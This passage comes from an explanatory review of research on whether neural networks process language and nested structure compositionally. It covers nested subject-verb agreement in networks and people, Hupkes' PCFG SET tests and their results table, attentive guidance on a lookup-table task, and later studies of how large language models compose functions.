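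The researchers then gave the same kinds of sentences to 61 Italian-speaking students, who had to spot wrong verbs. Like the network, the students made more errors on the inner verb than on the outer one. Distance alone would predict the opposite, so this is the kind of hypothesis Hupkes hoped to get from networks. But the students stayed above chance on the difficult inner verbs, though only just (p = 0.028). Moving the inner verb away from its subject made the network perform worse but had no clear effect of that kind on the students. Lakretz and colleagues suggest that the difference may be one of degree, with people able to keep track of two distant subjects and the network only one, but they did not test people on three.

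Transformers have no such bottleneck in memory, but they can still fail on nested sentences. In *Causal Transformers Perform Below Chance on Recursive Nested Constructions, Unlike Humans*, Lakretz, Desbordes and colleagues (2021) tested four versions of GPT-2 in English. The models did well on "The keys that the man holds are red", and the largest was nearly perfect. With three more words, as in "the man near the cabinets holds", they fell below chance on the inner verb. The title is broader than this result, which occurred in only one combination of singular and plural, where a singular inner subject stands between two plural nouns. All the models were also biased towards plural verbs in general.

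The comparison with people may also have been unfair. In *LLM and Human Modes of Representation* (2026), Shalom Lappin describes Lampinen's 2024 objection that people in these experiments receive instructions while the models get none. The Italian students, for instance, had 40 practice sentences per session and feedback after every answer. Lampinen gave two versions of the language model Chinchilla a prompt with two example sentences. The version with 7 billion weights did at least as well as people, and the one with 70 billion beat them on almost all the nested structures. Both improved further with eight examples.

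These results remove the evidence that Transformers can't handle nested agreement, but they don't make Transformers better models of people. A model that has no difficulty with this task does little to explain why people find it hard. Lappin attributes the Transformers' advantage to their better memory for earlier text.

Correct agreement also doesn't guarantee that a model has understood who did what. *The Dog the Cat Chased Stumped the Model* (2025) tests comprehension with 360 nested sentences, such as "The cat that the dog chased meowed", and 9,720 questions about them. As the nesting grew from one level to six, the accuracy of six language models fell and the gap in accuracy between plausible and implausible sentences widened. This suggests that the models relied more on plausibility and less on grammar. Models that reason before answering did better, but still sometimes chose the plausible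 reading over the grammatical one.

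## Do networks that solve a compositional task solve it compositionally?

The networks in the arithmetic experiment got nested sums right, but they used a shortcut instead of working out each bracket in turn. Whether that counts as compositional depends on the definition. Hupkes believes researchers disagree about neural networks partly because they define "compositional" differently. Some test whether a network can apply symbolic rules, some whether it can divide an input into reusable parts, and others whether it can process nested structure.

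The general principle that a whole gets its meaning from its parts and their combination doesn't settle the matter. Without a theory of syntax and meaning to go with it, the principle is "formally vacuous". One could treat every sentence as a single part, look up its meaning in an enormous dictionary, and still satisfy the principle. It also describes languages, not learners, so it leaves open what a network would have to do to count as compositional. Hupkes, Dankers and colleagues (2019), in *Compositionality decomposed*, therefore avoided a single definition and designed five separate tests:

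- Systematicity is the ability to recombine known parts. Someone who understands "brown dog" and "black cat" also understands "brown cat".
- Productivity is the ability to go beyond familiar lengths. Someone who understands "the friend of the farmer" should also cope with "the friend of the sister of the farmer".
- Substitutivity means that swapping a word for a synonym, such as "donut" for "doughnut", leaves the meaning of the whole unchanged.
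- Localism means that the meaning of a phrase depends only on its own parts, not on what surrounds it. In 14 − (2 + 3), one can work out the bracket first and replace it with 5.
- Overgeneralisation means applying a rule to an exception, as children do when they say "goed" instead of "went".

### An artificial language of string edits

To run the tests, the researchers created PCFG SET, an artificial language whose sentences are instructions for editing strings of letters. A probabilistic context-free grammar (PCFG) generates the sentences, and SET stands for "string edit task". The language has ten functions, which can be nested, as in `echo remove_first D , E F`. Here `remove_first` takes two strings, separated by a comma, and drops the first, which leaves E F. Then `echo` repeats the last letter, so the answer is E F F.

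The data set has 100,000 examples, whose lengths and nesting depths match those of English sentences in a translation corpus. No function receives the same arguments twice, so a network can't succeed by memorising answers. The researchers trained three kinds of encoder-decoder on it: an LSTM with attention, a Transformer, and a convolutional network, which combines neighbouring words in small windows and covers longer stretches by stacking layers. The table gives averages, in per cent, over three networks of each kind.

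| Test | LSTM | Convolutional | Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task accuracy | 79 | 85 | 92 |
| Systematicity | 53 | 56 | 72 |
| Productivity | 30 | 31 | 50 |
| Substitutivity, synonyms equally common | 75 | 92 | 96 |
| Substitutivity, one synonym rare | 60 | 58 | 90 |
| Localism | 46 | 59 | 54 |
| Overgeneralisation | 68 | 79 | 88 |

The first three rows show how often the whole output string was correct. The substitutivity and localism rows give a consistency score, which is the share of input pairs that should produce identical outputs and do, whether or not those outputs are correct. The last row shows the highest share of exceptions to which the networks applied the rule at any point in training.

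### What can a high accuracy hide?

For the systematicity test, the researchers removed four pairs of adjacent functions, such as `swap repeat`, from the training data and tested the networks on inputs that contained them. Each function still appeared in the training data in other combinations. The Transformer scored 72% on these inputs, compared with 92% on the ordinary test.

Hupkes offers two explanations for the drop. The functions in the missing pairs were slightly rarer in training, so the networks may have learned them less well. Or the networks may treat frequent pairs as single units. They could then solve `repeat copy swap echo X` by applying two familiar pairs instead of four functions. High accuracy on the ordinary test can't rule this out, because the training data cover every pair in that test. The new inputs may also be harder than average, but Hupkes doesn't report how the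 normally trained networks did on them, so it is unclear how much of the drop comes from the new pairs.

In the localism test, the researchers made each network solve an input one step at a time, starting with the innermost function. For `echo append C , prepend B , A`, they first gave it `prepend B , A`. They put its answer, A B, back into the input, then gave it `append C , A B`, and finally `echo C A B`, which gives C A B B. They compared this result with the network's answer to the whole input. The two answers matched in only about half the cases, although all the inputs came from the training data.

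Training strings had at most five letters, and most of the mistakes in a sample that the researchers checked by hand involved longer strings. A network might solve `reverse echo A B C D E` but fail on `reverse A B C D E E`, although the answer is the same. Hupkes infers that the network applies some combination of `echo` and `reverse` at once, rather than one after the other. She also suspects that the networks learn separate versions of a function for different string lengths. In a follow-up test, the LSTM's accuracy fell to zero at six letters, while the accuracy of the other two networks declined more gradually for most functions.

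These results are good evidence that the networks, especially the LSTM, had not learned functions that work on strings of any length. They are weaker evidence about the order in which a network computes its answer, because solving the input step by step often means reading a six-letter string, which the network never had to do in training. A network might handle six letters correctly as an intermediate result and still fail to read them as input.

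Length also causes trouble in the productivity test, where the training inputs had at most eight functions and the test inputs at least nine. Longer inputs offer more chances for error, so Hupkes compared the scores with those of normally trained networks on inputs with the same number of functions. The Transformer did worse without long examples in training, so it had trouble extending what it had learned. The LSTM and the convolutional network did about equally badly with or without them.

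A high score can also overstate how compositional a network is. In the harder substitutivity test, each synonym appeared only in inputs with a single function, about once for every 400 uses of the original word. The Transformer gave the same answer for both words in 90% of cases, but it may have learned each word separately and got both answers right. Hupkes therefore looked at pairs with at least one wrong answer, where a network that treated the words as synonyms should make the same mistake twice. The Transformer did so in 32% of these pairs, the LSTM in 14% and the convolutional network in 9%.

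### Is overgeneralising a sign of rule learning?

Hupkes counts overgeneralisation as evidence that a network has learned a rule. To test for this, the researchers gave four pairs of functions a new meaning. Normally, `reverse echo A B C` gives C C B A, but the altered training data gave A B C C. These exceptions made up 0.1% of the uses of the less common function in each pair. When overgeneralisation peaked, the Transformer gave the regular answer for 88% of the exceptions.

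The argument is partly persuasive. The training data never contained the regular answer for these pairs, so the networks must have worked it out from what the functions do in other examples. This also suggests that they don't depend entirely on familiar pairs. All three did better here than in the systematicity test, although the comparison is rough because the function pairs differ and the overgeneralisation score was taken at the point in training when it was highest.

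The result doesn't show what form the rule takes. A network can learn a strong regularity without representing an explicit rule, as David Rumelhart and James McClelland's network for English past tenses showed in 1986. The tendency to overgeneralise also depends on how rare the exceptions are. When Hupkes raised their share to 0.5%, the networks hardly overgeneralised. At 0.01%, the LSTM and the Transformer never learned the exceptions. The score therefore reflects the balance of evidence in the data as well as any preference for rules.

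A good model must eventually learn the exceptions, so more overgeneralisation isn't always better. The convolutional network and the Transformer gradually switched to the irregular answers. The LSTM stopped applying the rule but often produced answers that fit neither the rule nor the exception.

### Telling a network where to look

If networks fail because they divide the input into the wrong parts, showing them the right ones should help. Hupkes tested this with the lookup-table task, which Adam Liška and colleagues introduced in 2018. A lookup table maps each three-digit binary string to another. Given the input `001 t2 t1`, the network must look up 001 in table t2, then look up the result in table t1. If t2 turns 001 into 000 and t1 turns 000 into 011, the network should output 001, 000 and 011. The tables are easy to memorise, so the only difficulty is applying them in sequence.

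The task had eight tables and 64 possible pairs of them. Hupkes trained GRU encoder-decoders with attention and tested them on new inputs for familiar pairs, on new pairs, and on pairs with tables that the networks had only seen alone. At every size she tried, the networks learned the training data almost perfectly, but none averaged more than 30% on the held-out data, where guessing would give 0.2%.

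Hupkes, Singh and colleagues (2018), in *Learning compositionally through attentive guidance*, added a second term to the training loss, the error that training tries to reduce. It compares the network's attention with a target:

L = −(1/T) Σₜ Σᵢ aᵢ,ₜ log âᵢ,ₜ

Here T is the number of outputs, and âᵢ,ₜ is the network's attention weight on input word i when it produces output t. The target aᵢ,ₜ is 1 for the correct word and 0 for all others. In the example, the targets are 001 for the first output, t2 for the second and t1 for the third. If the network gives the correct word a weight of 0.4, the loss for that step is 0.92. With a weight of 0.9, it is 0.11. The network gets these targets only during training.

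Guided networks were nearly perfect on new inputs and did well on new pairs. They did slightly worse on tables they had only seen alone, and not every guided network fully solved that test, but even the worst one beat the best unguided network. Since guidance changes only the training, networks of this design can represent a compositional solution, but they don't learn it from correct answers alone.

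The two kinds of network also differ internally. In *On the Realization of Compositionality in Neural Networks*, Baan, Leible and colleagues (2019) found that diagnostic classifiers could identify the current table from the encoder's hidden state in both. Two units were enough to reach 95% of the classifier's full accuracy in guided networks, compared with an average of 35 in unguided networks. Baan and colleagues conclude that guided networks are more modular, with small groups of units for specific functions.

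They then kept only the 5% of units with the largest weights in a guided network. Accuracy on new pairs fell from 82.3% to 12.4%, but rose to 92.5% after more training. A few units are therefore enough for the task, although the original network also relied on the others.

The main limit of attentive guidance is that someone must already know the right way to divide the input. This is easy with lookup tables but much harder with ordinary sentences, where linguists may disagree about the parts. Hupkes points to a study that used readers' eye movements as guidance, which improved results on tasks such as detecting grammatical errors. In 2019, Kris Korrel and colleagues designed a network that solved the lookup-table task without extra guidance.

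### Better training and real language

Later work suggests that Transformers can do better on PCFG SET than the thesis reported. In *The Devil is in the Detail*, Csordás, Irie and Schmidhuber (2021) trained a Transformer for about 237 passes through the data instead of 25. It reached 65% accuracy on the productivity test, up from 50% in the thesis, and 87% on the systematicity test, up from 72%. They attribute the gains to longer training, but they had also changed how the network scales its word and position vectors. With the original scaling, long training gave unstable results that averaged 47% on productivity.

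Csordás and colleagues got further with two changes to the design. They used the same weights in every layer, so that a function the network learns in one layer is available in all the others, and they encoded the distance between words instead of each word's absolute position. Together, these changes raised productivity to 85% and systematicity to 96%. The low scores in the thesis therefore don't prove that Transformers have a basic limit. But Csordás and colleagues didn't repeat the localism test, so their better scores don't show whether the networks solve the task step by step.

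Real language raises a different problem, because strict localism is often wrong. In "She hated bananas and she liked dates", the first half helps settle what "dates" means. In *The Paradox of the Compositionality of Natural Language*, Dankers, Bruni and Hupkes (2021) adapted three of the tests to Transformers that translate English into Dutch. They measured consistency because a sentence can have several correct translations.

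Irrelevant context often affected the networks' translations. When two sentences were joined by "and", changing a noun in the first could change the translation of the second. Replacing "doughnut" with "donut" sometimes changed the rest of the translation, and in one context the networks occasionally translated the word as "ezel", which is Dutch for "donkey". But when Dankers and colleagues checked inconsistent translations by hand, only 40% of those from the systematicity test involved an error. Another 38% were harmless rephrasings, and most of the rest came from ambiguities in the English.

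With idioms, the networks had the opposite problem. Early in training they translated "by heart" literally, and only later learned the correct Dutch phrase, "uit het hoofd" ("from the head"). Overgeneralisation followed a similar course in PCFG SET. The networks could process phrases both locally and globally but didn't always use the right method. Networks trained on more data were more consistent, which is odd if the point of compositionality is to learn from few examples.

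Hupkes later broadened her work from compositionality to generalisation as a whole. In 2023, she and a large group of co-authors published a taxonomy that classifies studies by features such as their motivation, the type of generalisation they test and how the test data differ from the training data.

### Do current language models compose?

Large language models also use a mixture of methods. Khandelwal and Pavlick (2025), in *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?*, gave them two-step tasks, such as finding the opposite of a word and then translating that into Spanish. In a version of Llama 3 with three billion weights, they looked for the intermediate answer in the layers before the output. In the Spanish task, the opposite usually appeared before its translation. But when asked for the birth year of a film's director, the model often got the year right with no detectable trace of the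 director. Accuracy was only weakly related to how strongly the intermediate answer appeared.

This method could miss an intermediate answer that the model stores in an unusual form, although a second decoding method and interventions gave similar results. Khandelwal and Pavlick also found that models often fail at a two-step task even when they can do each step separately. On four of the tasks, GPT-4o failed in 49% of such cases, while o4-mini, a model of the same generation that reasons before answering, failed in 18%.

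Researchers disagree about whether further training can teach models to combine skills. Yuan, Chen and colleagues report in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))* that reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers, lets it acquire new skills by composing old ones. Their task uses nested string functions and closely resembles PCFG SET. *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules* (2026) extends the same task and also finds large gains across different depths of nesting.

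By contrast, *OMEGA* (2025) reports that models trained separately on two mathematical skills almost always failed on problems that needed both. *Select and Improve* (2026) suggests one reason for the disagreement. Reinforcement learning helped a model solve chains of three to five problems if it had first seen worked examples of two-problem chains. Without such examples, reinforcement learning made no difference, although the model could solve the individual problems. As with attentive guidance, the model needed some sign of how to combine the skills it already had.

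Another approach leaves the combining to a program outside the network. In *Language Model Harnesses can be Compositional Generalizers*, Zhang, Chakraborty and Khattab (2026) trained a language model inside a harness, the software through which a model uses tools and handles information. Their harness keeps a long text outside the model's input, and the model writes code that sends short pieces of the text to fresh copies of itself and combines their answers. After training only on short tasks, the system did well on tasks 2 to 64 times longer, while the same model without a harness improved less.

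This resembles the step-by-step procedure of the localism test, except that each piece stays short enough to be familiar. But the code does much of the composition, so the whole system's success is weak evidence about how the network itself processes a nested input.
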